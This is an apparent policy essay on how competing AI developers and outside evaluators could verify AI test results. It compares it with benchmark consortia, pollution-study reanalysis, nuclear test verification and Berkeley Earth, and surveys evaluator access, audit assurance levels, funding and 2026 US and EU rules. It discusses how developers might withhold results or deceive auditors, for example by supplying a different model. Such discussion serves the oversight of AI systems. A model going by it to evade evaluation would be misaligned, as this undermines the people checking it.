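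MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include competing chip makers, manages MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware and software. The benchmarks measure how fast a system trains or runs a given AI model, not what the model can do.

Under MLCommons's published rules, most of the checking happens before publication. On the day of the deadline, every entrant receives a summary of all the scores and can then read its rivals' code. Each company must review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the rule broken and the lines of code that break it. Companies file objections in the first week, answer them in the second and correct their entries in the third. MLCommons publishes all the results together in the fourth week. It scheduled 26 days for each of the two rounds in the second half of 2022.

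If discussion fails, the companies vote openly. Each has one vote, which it may use even in its own case. MLCommons defends this as a "balance of interests", since the other voters are competitors with their own conflicts of interest. The arrangement works less well when all of a company's rivals would like to exclude its unusual design. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%. After publication, any member can still object, and if the objection passes initial screening, someone without a conflict of interest investigates.

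Companies that enter the training benchmarks may also borrow certain settings from their rivals and resubmit, according to slides by Kanter, MLPerf's director. A company that loses therefore can't easily blame its choice of settings. The rules of an AI evaluation could likewise let Birch rerun its own model with Alder's prompts and scaffold before either score became final.

The system also hides much from outsiders. Companies can withdraw their results until the third week, long after they have seen everyone's scores. The committee's deliberations are confidential, and MLCommons deletes the private files after each round. The public can't tell whether a company withdrew an embarrassing result or corrected a serious fault. If AI developers had the same right to withdraw results, they could enter many tests and publish only the ones their models won.

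A company can also choose not to take part in MLPerf. Russell (2022) reported in *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* that MLPerf was struggling to attract more makers of AI chips after about four years, although 19 organisations took part in the round the article covered. Participation has since grown, and MLCommons (2026) called participation in the training round published in June a record. Even so, Intel did not compete with Nvidia and AMD on data-centre chips in another 2026 round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

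In that round, nine of AMD's partners tested AMD hardware and got scores within 4% of AMD's own. This was friendly replication, because the partners had no reason to embarrass AMD. Hostile parties should be able to replicate the results too, because AMD publishes software packages and step-by-step instructions for doing so. AMD also advertised some better scores it had obtained after the deadline. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to label such scores as unverified.

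### Air pollution and the Health Effects Institute

A chip maker can rerun a rival's benchmark in days, but nobody could quickly repeat the Harvard Six Cities study. The study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 Americans and found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. People in the most polluted city died at a 26% higher rate than people in the least polluted one (a relative risk of 1.26). A larger 1995 study based on American Cancer Society data found a relative risk of 1.17. The US Environmental Protection Agency used both studies to justify expensive limits on pollution. Critics wanted to check the data, but the Harvard researchers kept the participants' health records confidential.

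The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry jointly fund, organised a reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study. A team led by Daniel Krewski received access to the original data. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* explains that the team first audited a sample of the data and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested other statistical models. The institute published the findings in July 2000, along with a commentary.

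The reanalysis largely confirmed both studies, but two further findings make it look less like a rubber stamp. The risk from pollution was lower among better-educated people, and sulphur dioxide was also associated with mortality, so particles might not be the only cause.

Some opponents never accepted the studies. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010) still dismissed the associations as weak and put the cost of the limits at $70 billion a year or more. The reanalysis could show that the association was in the data, but it could not settle whether the limits were worth their cost. Some critics kept attacking the research as "secret science" because the public could not see the records. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, that scrutiny came from Congress and from the EPA itself, even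 though the EPA helps fund the institute that checked the data.

The Health Effects Institute has no power to punish anyone, so it depends on its reputation. It protected that reputation in 2002, when researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model that most studies of daily pollution and deaths had used. The institute published revised analyses of its own study of 90 cities, along with corrections to other studies that the EPA had selected.

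### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US had not ratified it by 1988. The Reagan administration argued that it couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately enough from seismic waves recorded far away. It preferred a hydrodynamic method, in which a cable runs down a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed shows how large the explosion is. Some scientists thought seismic estimates would be accurate enough, to within a factor of about 1.3, once calibrated for the Soviet test site.

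In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear bomb at its own test site and let the other measure the yield there with the hydrodynamic method.

Seismologists recorded the same explosions independently. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimates the size of the Soviet test at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres. The estimate relied on a formula fitted to tests in Nevada, where the rock transmits waves differently, so it could have been biased. Seismologists could check for such a bias using an explosion that both sides had also measured on site, which could also help them interpret older recordings. The Norwegian researchers Ringdal and Fyen (1988) had collected recordings made outside the Soviet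 Union of 94 presumed Soviet nuclear explosions since 1965. In 1989, Soviet scientists published data on 96 explosions at the site, and Ringdal (1989) cites these data.

The two governments agreed in 1990 on a protocol that allowed on-site measurements of large tests, and the treaty came into force that year. Relations between them had also improved, so the experiment doesn't fully explain the agreement. The experiment also didn't require either government to accept an embarrassing result. It mainly showed that each could measure the other's tests without unacceptable risk to either side's secrets.

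### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted that climate scientists had handled temperature records properly. His doubts came partly from Anthony Watts, a blogger and former TV weatherman, who argued that growing cities and badly placed weather stations exaggerated global warming. Muller set up the Berkeley Earth project to reanalyse the records. About a quarter of its money, $150,000, came from the Koch brothers, major funders of climate scepticism, according to Skepticblog's *Global Warming Skeptic Changes His Tune* (2011).

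The climate scientist Curry (2011) recalls that people on both sides at first thought the project was a good idea. Watts visited the team, helped select weather stations and said he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce" (Carbon Brief, *Sceptics make BEST u-turn as study indicates warming*). But in March 2011 Muller testified to Congress after analysing only 2% of the data, and sceptical bloggers, including Watts, turned against the project.

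That October, Berkeley Earth reported that the warming was real. Skeptical Science's *The BEST Kind of Skepticism* describes how Berkeley Earth tested Watts's theory and found that rural stations showed essentially the same warming trend as urban and badly placed ones, or a slightly stronger one.

Watts then withdrew his promise. The National Association of Scholars' *Independent Scientists Publish Pre-Peer Review Findings, Say "Global Warming is Real"* reports that he complained that the team had compared mismatched time periods and had announced its findings before peer review. He also said that sceptics did not dispute that the world was warming, only how much and why. His complaint about time periods was scientifically legitimate, and releasing the papers early gave him an easy reason to reject them. But he had not mentioned time periods or peer review in his promise, so nobody could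 hold him to it.

In 2012 Muller called himself a "converted skeptic" in The New York Times and attributed the warming to human activity. According to Carbon Brief's *The BEST is yet to come*, Watts released his own draft paper, which argued that poorly placed stations had doubled the estimate of US warming. Climate scientists at RealClimate (2012) found it odd that Muller had announced an unpublished paper in a newspaper, and odder that he had presented as news what scientists had known for almost two decades.

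### What goes with acceptance

| Case | Who pays and who runs it | What others can see | How objections are heard | Penalty | Did the losers accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Member companies do both | A full report on each main test | An audit, then 60 days for challenges and a vote | Removal, fines, expulsion | Mostly: Microsoft repeated its test, and Oracle withdrew its results but stayed |
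| SPEC | Member companies do both | Hardware, software and tuning options | A written procedure | A public warning on the result | Unclear |
| MLPerf | Member companies do both | All code, first for rivals and then for the public | About three weeks of review by rivals, then a vote if needed | Correction or removal | Hard to tell, because disputes are confidential |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and car makers pay; the institute chose an outside team | A full report, but not the health records | Published commentaries and revised analyses | None | Partly |
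| Joint Verification Experiment | The two governments did both | On-site measurements for both governments | Negotiation | None, but either could refuse the treaty | Neither side lost |
| Berkeley Earth | Private donors paid; Muller's team ran it | Papers, before peer review | Informal talks with critics | None | Muller changed his mind, but Watts did not |

These are selected cases that differ in subject, stakes and much else, so they can't prove which features produce acceptance.

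The losers who complied mostly had a reason to stay on good terms with the institution. Microsoft wanted to advertise its next TPC score, and it could return to the list within a month by fixing the fault. It repeated its test without agreeing that it had broken the rule, which it maintained was ambiguous. Watts, by contrast, lost nothing by rejecting Berkeley Earth's result, and accepting it would have meant giving up an argument he was known for.

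Opponents also seem more willing to accept evidence they have examined themselves. TPC and MLPerf members can read each other's reports or code, and the superpowers brought their own instruments. The critics of the pollution studies had to trust Krewski's team. Watts helped choose the stations, but he objected to the time periods and the publication date, which he did not control.

Mixed funding doesn't seem to be enough to persuade every critic. Some critics of pollution limits were not persuaded by research that the car industry helped fund, nor was Watts by research that the Koch brothers helped fund.

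The stakes may explain these differences as much as any of the factors above. A TPC result decides who can advertise the fastest database. The pollution and temperature studies affected policies that cost billions of dollars, so opponents had a reason to keep fighting however good the research was. Claims about whether an AI model is fast or cheap are probably more like TPC results, while claims about whether it is dangerous are more like the pollution and temperature studies.

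### Where AI evaluations differ

AI models change within months, so some of these procedures are too slow. In 2000, the Health Effects Institute reported its reanalysis of studies from 1993 and 1995. An AI model would be obsolete by the end of a reanalysis that slow. MLPerf's 26 days would be fast enough, but its standard timetable for creating a new benchmark starts 28 weeks before the deadline.

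The TPC refuses to reopen most accepted results because they matter commercially for only a short time. That policy would be reasonable for an AI company's sales claims but dangerous for a safety test, since people can keep using a downloadable model for years after an evaluator has wrongly cleared it.

An AI test also loses much of its value once developers have seen it. TPC and MLPerf can publish their tasks because a computer that processes a known set of transactions faster is usually faster in general, unless its maker used a trick like the one SPEC found in Intel's compiler. As in MLPerf, rivals in an AI evaluation could inspect the harness, the scaffold and the grading code before a run, but not the tasks.

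The nuclear experiment suggests a way to handle both problems. A bomb explodes only once, so both countries measured the same explosion. Alder and Birch could likewise observe a single run on new tasks, with each company's software recording and grading every attempt. If their scores differed, random variation in the model's answers could not explain the difference, and neither company would need the model to remain available or the tasks to stay secret afterwards.

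## Who tests frontier models, and on whose terms

Birch can watch Alder's model take a test only if Alder lets it in. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, have four kinds of tester, and only the last kind needs no invitation:

| Tester | Who chooses it | Usual access | Who controls publication | Could an opponent take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The developer | Everything | The developer | No |
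| An invited or paid evaluator | The developer | Queries to the model before release, often for days | The evaluator, within its contract | Only by invitation, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models |
| A government institute | The government, though the developer must usually agree | Early access, sometimes with safeguards off | The government, within any nondisclosure terms | Hardly ever |
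| Anyone with public access | Nobody | The released model with safeguards on, or the whole model if it is downloadable | The evaluator | Yes, within the terms of service |

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, described third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's findings, challenge them with other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer still decides when it needs an assessor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement as a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

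When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed both facts, but readers can't check whether OpenAI changed anything important.

Testers often have short deadlines as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to find a fault like the one in Singapore's GSM8K test.

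The main American government programme dates from a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order applies to models whose hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms protect the developer.

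Outsiders can't read the White House's rules for testing AI models. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The government gave large companies a preview of the framework but largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small company that suspects the tests favour its larger rivals therefore has no published rules to check.

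The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so outside experts can't catch its errors. Classifying a benchmark of hacking ability is reasonable, but there is much less reason to classify the list of participants or the procedure for disputing a result.

Evaluators with only public access, such as Epoch AI and most academics, can publish what they like, but they can't find a danger before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a product's safeguards may also hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may keep evaluators from running enough tests to get a statistically clear result. By contrast, anyone can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's open models and study their internals, so an American critic of a Chinese model often has better access than an invited evaluator of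 an American one.

### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can query the model but learn little about how the developer built or tested it. At AL2, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. At AL3, they can examine all of its internals, train it further, and get comprehensive information.

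The proposal is meant to clarify the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, that can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. This is their reading, and EU officials could adopt a different one.

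AL2 can help, for example, by giving evaluators log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers would need 100 tries to estimate that figure with a standard error of about 5 points. An evaluator who sees the log-probabilities can often get it from a single query.

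Competitors can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Developers also worry that an evaluator might leak their methods for blocking misuse, or accidentally carry know-how from one client to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and long evaluations can delay a release. Critics reply that evaluators with shallow access miss dangerous abilities, and that a developer who limits access can hide bad results. Charnock and colleagues think most of the developers' problems have known remedies, such as interfaces that let evaluators run certain analyses without receiving the model, document rooms on the company's premises, and accounts that expire. Banks and drug makers already admit inspectors on such terms.

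Security is a strong reason not to let Birch copy Alder's model, and a reasonable one not to let Birch's engineers see its internals. It is a much weaker reason to require Alder's approval of an evaluator's conclusions, because a company can check a report for trade secrets without having a veto over its findings.

The access an opponent needs also depends on the claim. To rerun Alder's test of 200 bugs, Birch needs only AL1, enough time, and a guarantee that Alder won't change the model. Testing a claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous requires more access, because a model that refuses every request may still have the ability, and further training might bring it out.

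### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including the models they use only internally, their security against theft, and how they make decisions about safety. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What it involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess particular systems | Yes: the best of current practice |
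| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and cover more of the company | No |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception by the company on anything important | No |

A hostile party often suspects that the company deceived the auditor, for instance by supplying a different model from the one it sells. Only AAL-4 would fully resolve that suspicion, and it needs technology and organisations that don't exist yet. Narrower suspicions are easier to resolve. If Birch doubts only that Alder tested the model it named, a matching hash may be enough.

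Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that test or insure AI systems, and those organisations would benefit if audits became standard. The proposal does set strict conditions for auditors, though. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, because a change to the model can make a conclusion misleading within days. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry.

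Auditors would also have to be free of commercial influence, which excludes Birch. But Birch could still help choose the neutral expert who takes its place. Each company could strike names from a list of qualified auditors, as parties to an arbitration often do, and the auditor would come from those left. Birch would learn none of Alder's secrets, but it could no longer complain that Alder had picked a sympathetic auditor.

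### Whether the money matters

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality, so checking their methods alone would probably not have revealed the difference. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, since companies may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed.

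Control over publication can distort the evidence even more. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles on 74 trials with the records of the US drug regulator, which had received the results of all of them. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator judged only 51% positive.

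I would expect the lesson about publication to transfer well to AI, because a developer that controls publication can likewise withhold disappointing tests.

The sponsorship effect seen in drug trials may not be the same size in AI evaluations. Drug makers always want their product to look effective, while an AI developer wants high scores on coding and low ones on bioweapons, so the bias could run in either direction. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses a large part of its work.

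An evaluator can depend on developers without taking their money. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs them to invite it back. Other funding sources raise other suspicions. People who think AI's risks are exaggerated may distrust an evaluator funded by donors who worry about those risks, just as critics of pollution limits distrusted research that the car industry had helped to fund.

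### A pooled fund

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a pooled fund that developers would pay into by a fixed formula. An independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than the rest to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they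 audited then polluted less.

This is stronger evidence than the drug reviews, because it comes from an experiment. But the experiment changed several things at once, so the pool may have mattered less than the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is also harder for AI than for chimney smoke, because a second evaluator needs the same model, scaffold and budget. Random assignment would help less in AI too, since few organisations can test a frontier model well. And a pool would not stop a developer from refusing access to an evaluator it disliked, unless the developer had agreed to accept any evaluator the independent body sent.

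The Federation of American Scientists proposes using existing federally funded research centres instead. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But they depend on the government and already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking. This arrangement might satisfy a rival American company, but it is unlikely to satisfy a Chinese one.

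### Evaluators whom nobody invited

An evaluator who can test a model without an invitation may still break the developer's terms. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to bypass its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden jailbreaking without its permission. Birch could run ordinary coding tasks under such terms, but testing whether safeguards withstand attack would violate them. Both companies also forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but this access was voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

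*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Account closure is probably the likelier threat. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, but that policy does not bind companies.

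Developers fairly object that someone planning a crime can also claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues therefore support targeted safe harbours that apply only to people who follow established good practice, and that leave no gap in liability. Whether these protect a hostile party depends largely on what counts as good faith. Birch wants Alder's model to do badly, and a rule about motives might exclude Birch for that reason alone. A rule about conduct, such as requiring researchers to report dangerous flaws privately first and leave other users' data alone, would protect Birch as much as a university.

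The EU Code of Practice contains a partial safe harbour for independent evaluators. Its signatories promise to give some evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against those who meet certain conditions for publishing their findings. But evaluators have to apply, and the company sets the criteria for accepting them.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Before release, signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators of their own choosing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

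The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand the access they need. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. An American company that considers the Commission hostile could therefore have to give access to an evaluator it would not have chosen.

The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require developers to involve any.

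In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the commitments with deadlines covers publishing the auditors' findings.

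Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but it is a good question. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Three bills in Congress would go further, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would set up evaluations and could block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing:

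- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent verification organisations would do it. The original bill of July 2026 already included independent audits, and its sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.
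- **MONITOR Act.** It also relies on independent verification organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE draft would do the most to stop developers from choosing their own examiners, and would give examiners the earliest access. It would not help a critic who distrusts the US government. Such a critic might find verification organisations more acceptable, provided developers can't choose a lenient one. President Trump opposed federal legislation as of September, so he could veto any of the bills.

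Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The June order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also notes that because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could hinder joint tests with allies such as Britain.

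Shared testing with China looks further away. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling incidents. Neither government seems to have announced plans to test models together or to let the other's evaluators examine a model before its release.
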